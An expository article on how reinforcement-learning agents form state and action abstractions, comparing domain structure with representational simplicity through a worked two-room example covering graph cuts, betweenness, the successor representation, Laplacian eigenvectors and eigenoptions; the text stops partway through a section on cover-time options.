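# What determines which abstractions a learning agent forms: the structure of the domain and the simplicity of the representation

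## What an abstraction is and what could guide its formation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error. An agent, which may be a program, a robot or an animal, acts on its surroundings, observes the result and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. In this setting, an abstraction is a simplified version of the agent's problem that treats many situations as one or combines a long series of small actions into a single choice.

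Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019), in *The value of abstraction*, a short review of the field, explain abstraction with the example of a hiker in a forest. The hiker is somewhere west of a river, and camp is just east of it. Knowing this, the hiker would naturally decide to cross the bridge and then walk to camp. The ideas "west of the river" and "cross the bridge" each cover a huge number of possibilities, the first of exact positions and the second of exact ways of walking. Without such abstractions, the hiker would have to plan in leg angles and arm swings. That would be infeasible for a whole forest, because the amount of exploration and planning required grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

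David Abel, who co-wrote the review, later drew the hiker's reduced problem with only six abstract states. Abel (2020) points out in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that these states leave out the weather and the hiker's exact orientation, and that they would be useless for some other problems.

### The learning problem in its standard form

Researchers usually write the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, transition probabilities *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) for landing in state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, a reward function *R*, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

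A policy π is a rule for behaviour: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

The hiker's state might be an exact position and posture, and the hiker might receive the reward on reaching the tent. Discounting then makes a short route worth more than a long one. An optimal policy gives every state the highest value any policy can give it.

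A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each concrete state to an abstract one. Ho and colleagues also count as abstractions schemes that keep the states separate but give them shared features. Abel's simplest example is a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. On a grid *N* cells wide and *M* cells long, the agent has *N* × *M* states, but its sideways position doesn't affect how to reach the exit. A function φ that keeps only the distance along the hall reduces these to *M* states and still allows the best policy.

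In most cases, two places that share an abstract state may lead to different places under the same action, so the abstract model has to average over them. Its predictions are wrong in detail but may still be good enough to act on.

Actions can be abstracted too. An option, or skill, is an action extended in time, with three components: the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule giving the probability of stopping in each state. "Cross the bridge" might start anywhere on the west bank, steer the hiker to the bridge and over it, and stop on the east bank. Because the option includes a policy, the hiker can respond to a fallen branch on the path. A macroaction is the special case in which the agent follows a fixed sequence of actions, such as ten steps forward, regardless of what it encounters.

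Options can reduce hundreds of small steps to a handful of decisions, but they also have a drawback. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a skill for opening doors. The skill spares the agent from working out the movements each time, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an odd push and jiggle. An agent that can choose only among its options may be unable to behave optimally.

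State abstractions and options often come in pairs, since one natural way to define an option is as a behavior that takes the agent from one abstract state to another. But Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, warns that it is easy to group states so that no option the agent can carry out connects the groups.

### Where the concept of river vegetation comes from

In many famous successes of reinforcement learning, people supplied the abstraction. Konidaris's example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in about four hours of self-play. Its designers gave it the board as an eight-by-eight array of pieces, and the legal moves as its actions. A robot viewing a real chessboard through a camera is given neither. It would have to learn that the lighting and the colour of the squares are irrelevant, and that a pawn on e2 is the same thing from every angle.

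Ho and colleagues illustrate the problem with a second camping story. Someone learning to fish tries a few spots along a river at random and finds that some stretches have more vegetation than others. The learner can then explore better by deliberately fishing in both kinds of place. If the best catches come from thick vegetation, the learner can also generalise, and look for similar places on a different river on the next trip. The concept of thick vegetation clearly helps the learner. They then ask "what determines the identification of such a concept in general?" and discuss two answers.

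One possible guide is domain structure, which Ho and colleagues define as the pattern of connections between states. Locations west of the river are well connected to one another and poorly connected to locations on the east side, so an agent that grouped states by their connections could form the abstraction "west of the river" without anyone naming it. Early methods looked for bottlenecks such as the bridge. Later ones use the successor representation, which describes each state by the states the agent expects to visit from it. These abstractions carry no information about reward. Ho and colleagues see that as a strength because the abstractions stay valid when the rewards change, as when the hiker moves camp.

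The other answer is representational simplicity. An agent has finite memory, so it benefits from compression, which means storing the same information in less space. Ho and colleagues add that a bias towards simple, unifying representations protects against overfitting, where a learner fits one task so closely that it does badly on the next. But simplicity has to be balanced by something else, because the simplest representation lumps every state together and no agent can act well on that. In curiosity-driven learning, one of the review's examples, the balance comes from a drive towards experiences that the current compact model fits badly.

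Ho and colleagues present these as two ways in which abstraction can guide exploration and generalisation. They do not test one against the other, and their account allows a single agent to use both. The rest of the review covers other benefits of abstraction, such as faster planning and the option of accepting a slightly worse solution in return for quicker learning. The conclusion mentions another possible influence on which abstractions form, the need to communicate and coordinate with others.

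The fishing story does not fit either answer very well. Two weedy spots may lie on different rivers, with no short path between them, so connectivity gives no reason to group them. Simplicity favours having few categories, but sorting the spots by rock colour would be just as simple. Sorting by vegetation is useful because vegetation predicts the catch, which is the reward.

### A domain with two rooms

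A domain with only six states makes it easier to see what each answer implies. States 1, 2 and 3 make up one room, and states 4, 5 and 6 make up the other. Within a room, the agent can move directly between any two states. The only way from one room to the other is the door between states 3 and 4.

```
1           5
| \       / |
|   3---4   |
| /       \ |
2           6
```

Each line represents a reversible move that always succeeds. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020) use the same convention in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, and it means the graph can replace the transition probabilities in the MDP. The drawing doesn't show rewards, tasks, where the agent usually starts, or whether it ever has a reason to leave its room. Most people will still see two groups in it, but that doesn't settle whether a learning agent would form the same two, or why.

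### Usefulness, discovery and cause

The question "why this abstraction?" can mean at least three things: what makes the abstraction useful, what procedure would find it, and what caused a particular agent to form it. People easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) show in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* that the usefulness of a hierarchy depends on which skills it contains. They simulated agents that had to find their way to a goal through a grid of connected rooms. An agent given ready-made skills for reaching the doorways learned the shortest route much faster than a "flat" agent with no skills, while an agent given skills for walking into corners learned it much more slowly than the flat agent. They define the best hierarchy as the one that makes it easiest, on average, to discover the solutions to a given *set of tasks*. By that definition,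 the best grouping of the two-room domain depends on the tasks the agent will have to do there.

The best abstraction can be hard to find even when it is well defined. Konidaris notes that even a very simple version of choosing the best options is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. Practical procedures take shortcuts, such as searching the graph for bottlenecks. Solway and colleagues regard these shortcuts as approximations to their optimum and expect the two to differ in some cases. Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a good hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the original problem without one. They also report that researchers have proposed so many objectives for option discovery that methods are often hard to compare, and that it remains unclear what good structure is.

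Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. An agent may have an abstraction because its designer wrote it in, because its learning algorithm searched for abstractions of that sort, or because it arose as a by-product of learning something else. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes what looks like a by-product in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that learned to navigate mazes from the experience in its input. As that experience accumulated, the network's internal representations formed a branching pattern that roughly matched the branching layout of the maze, although the training objective did not specify this. The pattern was much the same with or without reward.

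That is good evidence that an agent can learn a domain's structure without a procedure for finding clusters, but weaker evidence that structure rather than simplicity determined which abstractions it formed. The network captured the coarse layout but not the fine detail, which one would also expect if it were under pressure to keep its representation simple. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed, for instance by changing the tasks while keeping the same graph.

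### What "simple" measures

Simplicity can be measured in several ways, which may rank abstractions differently. The most obvious measure is the number of abstract states. In an example from *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two states count as the same if sequences of actions have equivalent outcomes from both. Using sequences of six actions divided a small test domain into 370 abstract states, and longer sequences added no more. Using sequences of three actions gave only 217. The smaller set merges some states that differ, but it leaves fewer states to learn behaviour for and may make that behaviour easier to reuse. Even 370 was far from the minimum, since many coarser groupings would have kept everything relevant to expected reward.

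A different measure of complexity is the number of bits of information that the abstract state carries about the concrete one. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) sets limits of this kind, one for states and one for actions. This measure can rank abstractions differently from a count of abstract states. If an abstraction has a hundred states but the agent spends 99 per cent of its time in one of them, the abstract state carries well under one bit on average. An abstraction with two states that the agent occupies equally often carries exactly one bit, so it is more complex by this measure even though it has far fewer states.

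Solway and colleagues use a third measure, description length. They count the bits needed to describe the agent's *behaviour*, meaning the solutions to all its tasks, using the skills it has. Adding a skill can shorten this description even though it enlarges the agent's repertoire.

Each of these measures can pick out an abstraction only after someone specifies what the representation must preserve. Rosas's scheme limits information, but reward is still part of how it defines an error, because the penalty for confusing two state-action pairs depends partly on how much their rewards differ.

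### Reward and tasks as further candidates

Reward can also guide the choice of abstraction directly. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), an agent starts with a set of candidate abstractions and scores each by how well it predicts value. The paper compares this agent with others that score each candidate by how well it predicts its own abstract states. On one set of candidates, the agents that ignore value lose reward, relative to optimal behaviour, in proportion to the length of training, while the value-scoring agent's total loss grows more slowly. This theoretical result concerns which abstractions are useful to an agent, and it doesn't show what people or trained networks actually do.

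There is evidence about what causes people to form particular abstractions. Tomov and colleagues built a model in which a learner infers hidden clusters of states from its experience. The model predicts that the clusters depend on how the states are connected, where the rewards are, and which tasks come up. They write that earlier studies had looked only at the connections. In one experiment, they varied the tasks people had to do in a graph whose connections favoured no particular grouping, and found that the tasks alone were enough to produce clusters.

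## Grouping states by how they are connected

An agent that groups states by their connections needs a record of those connections, usually a transition graph, which has a node for each state and an edge wherever some action can take the agent from one state to another. The agent can build the graph from experience by adding an edge each time it makes a new move. Early methods searched this graph for bottlenecks, but most current ones give each state a position in an abstract space where well-connected states lie close together.

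### Doorways and cuts

McGovern and Barto published one of the early methods in 2001. As Klissarov and colleagues describe it, the agent sorts its past attempts at a task into successes and failures, then looks for states that are likely to appear in the successes and unlikely to appear in the failures. If the goal is in the next room, the doorway is such a state. The method relies on a goal as well as on how states are connected, and the agent has to solve the task before it can find the states that would help it.

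Menache, Mannor and Shimkin's *Q-Cut* (2002) uses the graph as a whole, treating it as a network of pipes. The capacity of the pipe from state *i* to state *j* is the share of the agent's visits to *i* after which it went straight to *j*. The algorithm picks a source and a target, then finds the minimum cut, which is the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose removal would separate the two. Standard methods find this cut efficiently.

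Suppose an agent in the two-room domain chooses with equal probability among the moves available in each state. Let state 1 be the source and state 5 the target. The pipe from state 3 to state 4 has a capacity of 1/3, because the agent leaves state 3 through the door a third of the time. The pipes from state 1 to its neighbours have a total capacity of 1, so the minimum cut is at the door.

In other domains the minimum cut may separate only a state or two in a corner from the rest. To avoid this, Menache and colleagues score each cut by multiplying the numbers of states on its two sides and dividing by the number of connections it cuts. The cut at the door scores 3 × 3 / 1 = 9, while separating states 1 and 2 from the rest scores 2 × 4 / 2 = 4. If a cut's score passes a threshold, the agent adopts the state on the far side, here state 4, as a subgoal.

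They tested the algorithm in a larger two-room maze, where the agent started each attempt somewhere in the left room and had to find a goal in the right one. The agent improved noticeably within two or three attempts. McGovern and Barto's method had needed about 25 in the same maze, because the agent has to pass through a doorway many times before that method can distinguish it from other often-visited states. A minimum cut can identify a passage that the agent has used only a few times.

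A cut divides a domain into regions as well as identifying the doors between them. *Dynamic Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning via Clustering* (Mannor, Menache and colleagues, 2004) starts from the regions. The agent clusters its map of the domain and then learns behaviours for getting from one cluster to another. Klissarov and colleagues report that a 2023 method by Evans and Şimşek extends this to several levels, so that rooms can be grouped into floors and floors into buildings, with skills of a different duration at each level.

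### Betweenness

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, argue that cuts capture only indirectly what makes a doorway useful. In their view it is useful because it lies on the way between so many pairs of places. Betweenness centrality measures this directly. For a state *v*,

$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}$$

where σ*ₛₜ* is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t*, σ*ₛₜ*(*v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*, and *wₛₜ* is a weight that says how much the pair matters.

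With all weights equal to 1 and each pair counted once, state 3 in the two-room domain scores 6, because every shortest path from state 1 or 2 to state 4, 5 or 6 passes through it, which makes six pairs. By symmetry, state 4 also scores 6. The other four states score 0 because no shortest path between two other states passes through them. Şimşek and Barto choose as subgoals the states that score at least as high as all their neighbours. States 3 and 4 tie, so both qualify.

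Betweenness can find subgoals that graph partitioning would miss. One test domain is a grid with an extra action that jumps between two distant squares. Many shortest paths use the jump, so betweenness peaks at both ends of it. Graph partitioning doesn't pick out these squares, because removing the jump wouldn't split the grid. Betweenness also works in domains that aren't spatial. In a simulated playroom, an agent can switch a light and some music on and off, and can frighten a toy monkey by ringing a bell while the music plays. The graph of this domain has six clusters, one for each possible combination of light, music and monkey, and betweenness peaks where clusters meet.

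Şimşek and Barto included the weights to take account of reward, and they also let the length of a path depend on the penalties for its moves. In one of their grids, the penalty is 0.001 for moves from light squares and 0.1 for moves from dark squares. The best routes pass through two gaps in the dark squares, and the algorithm picks these gaps as subgoals. The grid has no walls there, so these subgoals come from the rewards. Betweenness measures domain structure, as Ho and colleagues define it, only when all moves have the same penalty and all pairs of states have equal weight.

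Computing exact betweenness also requires the whole graph, and the time it takes grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of edges. Şimşek and Barto suggest a procedure that needs less computation. The agent builds small graphs from short stretches of experience, finds the local peaks in betweenness in each, and keeps the states that are peaks often enough. The agent still has to recognise states it has visited before, which is difficult when states are camera images.

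### Counting future visits

Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, define it by a formula equivalent to

$$\Psi_{\pi}(s, s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \Pr(S_t = s' \mid S_0 = s, \pi)$$

Each term is the chance that the agent is in *s′* after *t* steps, multiplied by γ once for each step. The entry for *s* and *s′* is therefore the expected number of visits to *s′* by an agent that starts in *s* and follows policy π, with later visits counting for less. Two places on opposite sides of a wall get quite different descriptions if the walk between them is long, even if they are close in a straight line.

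Let **P** be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the policy. The probabilities for two steps are **P**², for three steps **P**³, and so on. Adding these up with their discounts gives a geometric series, which has a closed form:

$$\Psi_{\pi} = \mathbf{I} + \gamma \mathbf{P} + \gamma^2 \mathbf{P}^2 + \dots = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma \mathbf{P})^{-1}$$

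For an agent wandering at random through the two rooms with γ = 0.9, the formula gives these expected visits:

| Starting state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 1.91 | 2.46 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 2.60 | 2.46 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 3.01 | 1.77 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.77 | 3.01 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 2.46 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
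| 6 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 2.46 | 1.91 | 2.60 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 discounted visits. An agent that starts in state 1 makes about 70 per cent of these visits in its own room. The rows for states 1 and 2 are nearly the same and quite different from those for states 5 and 6, so the two rooms are already visible in the table.

An agent doesn't need to know **P** to learn this table. After each move from *s* to *s′*, it can adjust its estimate for every state *j* by temporal-difference learning, which nudges a prediction towards a slightly better-informed one:

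$$\hat\Psi(s, j) \leftarrow (1 - \eta)\,\hat\Psi(s, j) + \eta\,\big(c_j + \gamma\,\hat\Psi(s', j)\big)$$

η is the size of the adjustment, and *cⱼ* is 1 if *j* is the state the agent has just left and 0 otherwise. Suppose η is 0.1 and every estimate starts at zero. The agent first moves from 3 to 4, which raises its estimate for the pair (3, 3) to 0.1. If it later moves from 1 to 3, its estimate for (1, 1) rises to 0.1, and its estimate for (1, 3) rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. In this way, information about distant states spreads backwards through the table over many moves.

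The successor representation also separates the domain from the reward. If **r** lists the expected immediate reward in each state, the value of every state under the policy is

$$\mathbf{v}_{\pi} = \Psi_{\pi}\,\mathbf{r}$$

If state 5 gives a reward of 1 and the others give none, the values of the six states are the column for state 5: 0.79, 0.79, 0.97, 1.64, 2.60 and 1.91. If the reward moves to state 2, the new values are the column for state 2, and the agent doesn't have to relearn anything. But these values assume that the agent moves at random. To act well, it has to improve its policy, which changes the table. Successor features generalise this approach by replacing visits to individual states with features that states share.

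### Why the leading eigenvectors separate the rooms

Most methods use this table's eigenvectors to group the states. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per state, such that replacing each state's number with the average over the states the agent might move to next multiplies the whole list by a constant λ, the eigenvalue. A list of all 1s is always an eigenvector with λ = 1, because averaging doesn't change it. Since that list is the same for every domain, the informative eigenvector is the one with the next-largest eigenvalue.

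The two-room domain is symmetric, so one can look for an eigenvector of the form (1, 1, *b*, −*b*, −1, −1). State 1 has neighbours 2 and 3, which gives λ = (1 + *b*)/2. State 3 has neighbours 1, 2 and 4, which gives λ*b* = (2 − *b*)/3. Eliminating *b* leaves

$$6\lambda^2 - \lambda - 3 = 0, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1 + \sqrt{73}}{12} \approx 0.795, \qquad b = 2\lambda - 1 \approx 0.59$$

The eigenvector is therefore proportional to (1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1). It is positive in one room and negative in the other, so an agent that groups states by sign recovers the two rooms. The entries for states 3 and 4 are closer to zero, which means these states are less typical of their rooms than the others.

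The successor representation has the same eigenvectors as **P**, but each eigenvalue λ becomes 1/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.9, the constant eigenvector has eigenvalue 10, the one that separates the rooms has 3.52, and the other four have at most 0.87. Much of the table therefore comes from two patterns, the constant one and the division into rooms.

To see why leading eigenvectors change slowly within a region, it helps to measure how much a list of numbers *x* varies over the graph. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard measure built on the graph Laplacian **L** = **D** − **W**, where **W** holds the strength of each connection and **D** the total strength of the connections at each state. Counting each connection once,

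$$x^{\top}\mathbf{L}x = \sum_{\text{connections } \{i,j\}} W_{ij}\,\big(x(i) - x(j)\big)^2$$

Each connection between two states with different numbers in the list adds a penalty. Dividing the total penalty by the sum of *x*(*i*)², weighted by each state's number of connections, allows a fair comparison between lists. The leading eigenvectors then have the smallest penalties.

A list that varies inside a well-connected region is penalized at many connections, while a list whose largest change is at a door is penalized for that change only once. For (1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1), the penalty is 0.205 after division, and about two-thirds of it comes from the door. The list (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which gives opposite values to two states in the same room, is also an eigenvector, but its penalty is 1.5.

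The penalty of 0.205 is 1 − λ, and it is related to how good a cut the graph allows. The ratio for a cut is the number of connections it breaks divided by the number of connection ends on the smaller side, and a lower ratio means a better cut. The best cut of the two-room domain breaks one connection and leaves seven ends on each side, so its ratio *h* is 1/7, or about 0.143. By Cheeger's inequality, the penalty must lie between *h*²/2 and 2*h*, or between 0.010 and 0.286 here. A small penalty therefore indicates a narrow passage, which an agent can detect without searching through all the cuts.

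In 2005, Mahadevan proposed using eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian as building blocks for value functions in reinforcement learning, under the name proto-value functions. Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017) prove in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* that these eigenvectors are equivalent to those of the successor representation, and they credit Stachenfeld and colleagues with first discussing the link explicitly in 2014.

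The equivalence holds only if both matrices describe an agent that chooses its actions uniformly at random and the graph has symmetric connections. The proof uses the normalised Laplacian, **D**^(−1/2)(**D** − **W**)**D**^(−1/2), and multiplying each successor eigenvector by **D**^(1/2) gives the matching proto-value function. This multiplication doesn't change the eigenvector's direction when every state offers the same number of actions, as in many problems. In the two-room domain, states 3 and 4 have three moves and the others have two, so the proto-value function is proportional to (1, 1, 0.72, −0.72, −1, −1). Its signs match those of the successor eigenvector, so it separates the states into the same two rooms.

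The eigenvalues also appear in reverse order, so the smallest of the Laplacian correspond to the largest of the successor representation. This is convenient in practice because noise in the data affects estimates of the largest eigenvalues less.

Larger domains need more than one eigenvector. In a grid of four rooms, Machado, Barreto and colleagues show that the leading non-constant eigenvectors contrast rooms at opposite corners, while later ones vary over shorter distances. A skill that moves the agent toward states with higher values on one of these eigenvectors is called an eigenoption.

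Another approach uses several eigenvectors as coordinates and clusters the states in the resulting space. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) divides each coordinate by the square root of its Laplacian eigenvalue. The squared distance between two states then approximates their commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from one to the other and back. In the two-room domain, states 1 and 2 are one step apart, and so are states 3 and 4. But the average round trip is 9.3 steps for the first pair and 14 for the second, because a random walk seldom reaches the door. Between states 1 and 5, it is 32.7 steps.

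### The same graph under a different policy

All these figures are for an agent that moves at random. The successor representation depends on both the graph, which determines which moves are possible, and the policy, which determines how often the agent makes them.

Suppose an agent in the same two rooms prefers the door. From state 3 or 4, it goes through the door with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the other two moves at random. The second eigenvalue falls to 0.53, and its eigenvector becomes proportional to (1, 1, 0.07, −0.07, −1, −1). The sign still separates the rooms, but the largest gaps between values are now within each room. An agent that clustered these values would naturally form three groups: states 1 and 2, states 3 and 4, and states 5 and 6. The connections are the same as before, so the change in grouping comes entirely from the agent's behaviour.

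The transition graph does not depend on reward, but an agent that has learned to seek reward will gather data that reflect where the rewards were. Abstractions learned from those data can therefore depend on reward, even though the formula for **Ψ** does not include it.

The usual theory assumes a uniform policy and symmetric transitions. Giorgi and colleagues drop both assumptions. They define a Laplacian that averages the agent's transitions with the same transitions run backwards in time, each weighted by how often the agent visits the states involved. The usual tools then apply to any policy that eventually reaches every state, but the groups still depend on the policy.

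Their main result also shows a drawback of narrow passages. If an agent approximates its value function with the *k* leading eigenvectors, part of the bound on its error is proportional to 1/√(λ₂λₖ₊₁), where λ₂ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian. A narrow passage makes λ₂ small and the bound large. So the weak connections that make regions easy to tell apart also weaken the guarantee that a few eigenvectors will represent values well. Adding eigenvectors reduces the error but makes the representation larger.

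### Places the agent has not been

An agent can't group states it has never seen. If it hasn't yet found the door between states 3 and 4, its table has nothing in the rows for the second room, and the leading eigenvectors describe only the inside of the first room. This makes the problem circular, because the agent has to explore well to build a good map, but early on, the map is mainly useful for exploring.

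Machado, Barreto and colleagues propose solving this problem with a cycle in which the agent collects some experience, learns a representation from it, derives skills that lead to the edge of the known region, and uses them to collect better experience. Klissarov and colleagues describe a different approach by Theophilou and Şimşek (2025), which adds counts of how often the agent has visited each state to the Laplacian representation. In domains small enough to list every state in a table, this produced skills that explore better, and it also handled irreversible moves better. But visit counts depend on the agent's history, so the resulting groups no longer depend only on how the states are connected.

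### From a table to a neural network

An agent can't keep a table with one row per state when each observation is an image. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that learning actions directly from raw observations uses data less efficiently as environments grow more complex, and that small changes in the environment can disrupt what the agent has learned. Many methods therefore train a network to turn each observation into a short list of features first.

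Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues did this for the successor representation. Their network compressed screens from Atari video games into features and predicted the discounted sum of each feature over the future. Later methods mostly estimate the Laplacian eigenvectors directly. The agent samples a state *s* and a state *s′* that soon follows it, and trains a network with outputs ψ₁ to ψ*ₖ* to make this quantity small:

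$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\psi_i(s) - \psi_i(s')\big)^2\right] + \text{penalty}$$

The first part is the earlier penalty on connections, estimated from samples so the agent never has to build the graph. Alone, it could be minimized by a useless network that outputs the same number for every state. The added penalty prevents this by requiring the features to have a fixed size and be uncorrelated. Early versions could still learn arbitrary mixtures of the eigenvectors. A 2023 objective by Gomez and colleagues recovers the individual eigenvectors, and both Shehmar and colleagues and the Atari work below use it.

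Shehmar and colleagues tested how well such features capture connectivity by using them for planning. In one set of mazes, the agent saw only an image of its position and tried to move steadily closer to the goal, with distance measured in the learned space. In a spiral maze, where places on neighbouring turns look close but are far apart along the path, the agent reached the goal 91 per cent of the time. With PcLast, an earlier method that learns its space differently, it succeeded 35 per cent of the time. When both methods could also divide the maze into 16 clusters and plan a route between them, the success rates rose to 94 and 60 per cent. The clusters added little to Shehmar and colleagues' method because its learned distances were already so good.

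The agents in those mazes learned from data collected in advance, so they did not have to explore. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) address exploration with Wayfarer, an agent that learns its Laplacian features from pixels while it plays. It starts by acting at random, and its features change as its skills take it to new places. They report that the smoothest features come to identify weakly connected regions of a game. Their evidence for how the learned skills behave comes from inspecting selected games, and they call it anecdotal.

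Laplacian features pick out whatever changes slowly. When an agent learns from pixels, that may be a countdown timer or passing traffic, which the agent can't influence. This problem isn't visible in the two-room domain. To address it, Wayfarer also trains the same network to work out from two observations what action the agent took after the first, which favours information about things the agent can control. Removing this second task lowered the agent's overall scores across ten difficult games. The task also influences which differences between observations count, so Wayfarer doesn't group observations by their connections alone.

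Two failures that Shehmar and colleagues report are harder to attribute to a lack of data. Some of their mazes contain teleporters, which work in one direction and sometimes drop the agent in a region it can't leave. The standard objective treats every connection as two-way, so the network placed the teleporters' entrances and exits close together, in a single cluster. This drew the agent towards the teleporters despite the risk. When the agent was a simple ball and the data consisted of short trajectories, the planner succeeded 98 per cent of the time in the largest ordinary maze and 13 per cent of the time in the teleporter maze. Giorgi and colleagues' Laplacian would not obviously help, because it also averages forward and backward moves.

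The other failure involved a robot arm moving cubes. The success rate fell from 68 per cent with one cube to 2 per cent with two, where the best competing method reached 40 per cent. Shehmar and colleagues attribute this to the representation being global. Two situations in which the arm moves one cube in exactly the same way can be far apart in the representation if the other cube is in a different place, because getting from one situation to the other takes many steps. This distance reflects how the states are connected, but an abstraction for moving the first cube would be more useful if it ignored the second.

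## Skills built from connectivity and how they change exploration

A map of how states are connected doesn't give an agent anything new to do until the agent turns it into options. Most methods do this with the cycle mentioned earlier, which Machado, Barreto and colleagues call representation-driven option discovery. It has five steps:

1. The agent collects samples, at first by choosing its moves at random, and records each transition.
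2. It learns a representation, such as the successor representation, from the recorded transitions.
3. It derives an internal reward from the representation. This reward comes from the agent's own calculations and has nothing to do with the reward in the domain.
4. It learns a policy that maximises the internal reward.
5. It works out where the new option may start and when it should stop, and adds the option to its set.

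The agent then resumes collecting samples and can now choose the new option as well as single moves. An agent that picks single moves at random tends to stay near its starting point. With an option, it follows one course for many steps and so gets to places it rarely reached before.

### Climbing an eigenvector

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced eigenoptions. Each one takes its internal reward from an eigenvector **e**, which gives every state a number. For a move from *s* to *s′*, the reward is

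$$r^{\mathbf{e}}(s, s') = \mathbf{e}(s') - \mathbf{e}(s)$$

An eigenvector assigns a number to each state, and the agent's reward for a move is the change in that number, which is negative when the number falls. In the two-room domain, the eigenvector that separates the rooms is (1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1). Moving from state 5 through states 4 and 3 to state 1 therefore earns rewards of 0.41, 1.18 and 0.41. Since most moves have a nonzero reward, the agent gets frequent feedback while it learns the policy.

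Machado, Bellemare and Bowling decide where an eigenoption stops by adding a "terminate" action with a value of zero. The option stops in any state where no other action has a positive value, and it may start in all the other states. In the example, it stops in states 1 and 2 and may start in states 3, 4, 5 and 6. It stops in states 1 and 2 because moving between them earns nothing, and an agent that leaves for state 3 loses 0.41 immediately and can only regain it later, at a discount. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling also prove that every eigenoption stops somewhere if the domain is finite and γ is below 1.

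The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so each eigenvector produces two options. Reversing the signs here gives an option that starts in states 1 to 4 and ends in state 5 or 6. The first pair of eigenoptions therefore leads to the corners farthest from the door, whereas a bottleneck option leads to the door.

A later eigenoption does lead to the door. The next eigenvector of the two-room domain is proportional to (1, 1, −1.33, −1.33, 1, 1). With its signs reversed, it is highest in states 3 and 4, so its option ends at the door. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling found a similar order in a four-room grid, where the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway.

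One graph can therefore support different skills, and which are useful depends on what the agent will do with them. Suppose an agent explores the two rooms by choosing with equal probability among the moves and options available in each state. The table shows the average number of decisions it needs to get from state 1 to state 5, in the other room, and to state 2, in the same room. Each use of an option counts as one decision, and an eigenoption that can end in two states ends in each half the time.

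| Options available | From 1 to 5 | From 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 4.7 |
| Two bottleneck options, one through the door in each direction | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| One eigenoption, ending in state 1 or 2 | 35.3 | 2.5 |
| Both eigenoptions | 5.3 | 4.3 |

The bottleneck options help the agent change rooms, but they make state 2 harder to reach because they keep pulling the agent away from the corners. A single eigenoption makes it harder to change rooms than having no options, because it pulls the agent back whenever the agent gets near the other room. Adding the opposite eigenoption makes both trips shorter than they were without options.

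Machado, Bellemare and Bowling found the same effects in larger domains: an open ten-by-ten grid, an I-shaped maze and the four rooms. They measured diffusion time, the average number of decisions a random explorer needs to get from one state to another, over all pairs of states. The first few eigenoptions made it longer, but larger sets made it much shorter. In the four rooms, options that led only to doorways also made it longer, because an agent with those options kept changing rooms and seldom took enough single steps in a row to reach an outer corner.

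Doorways can still be useful subgoals for a planner, which can consider an option without taking it, whereas a random explorer ends up wherever the option it picks leads.

### Joining the two most distant states

Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, start from a more explicit goal. Before an agent has found any reward, the reward could be anywhere, so they look for options that reduce the cover time, the number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state. For a graph with *n* states, the expected cover time *C* satisfies

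$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \frac{n^2 \ln n}{\lambda_2}\,\big(1 + o(1)\big)$$

λ₂ is again the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, here of the normalised Laplacian, so a narrow passage weakens this guarantee too. The *o*(1) term approaches zero as the graph grows.

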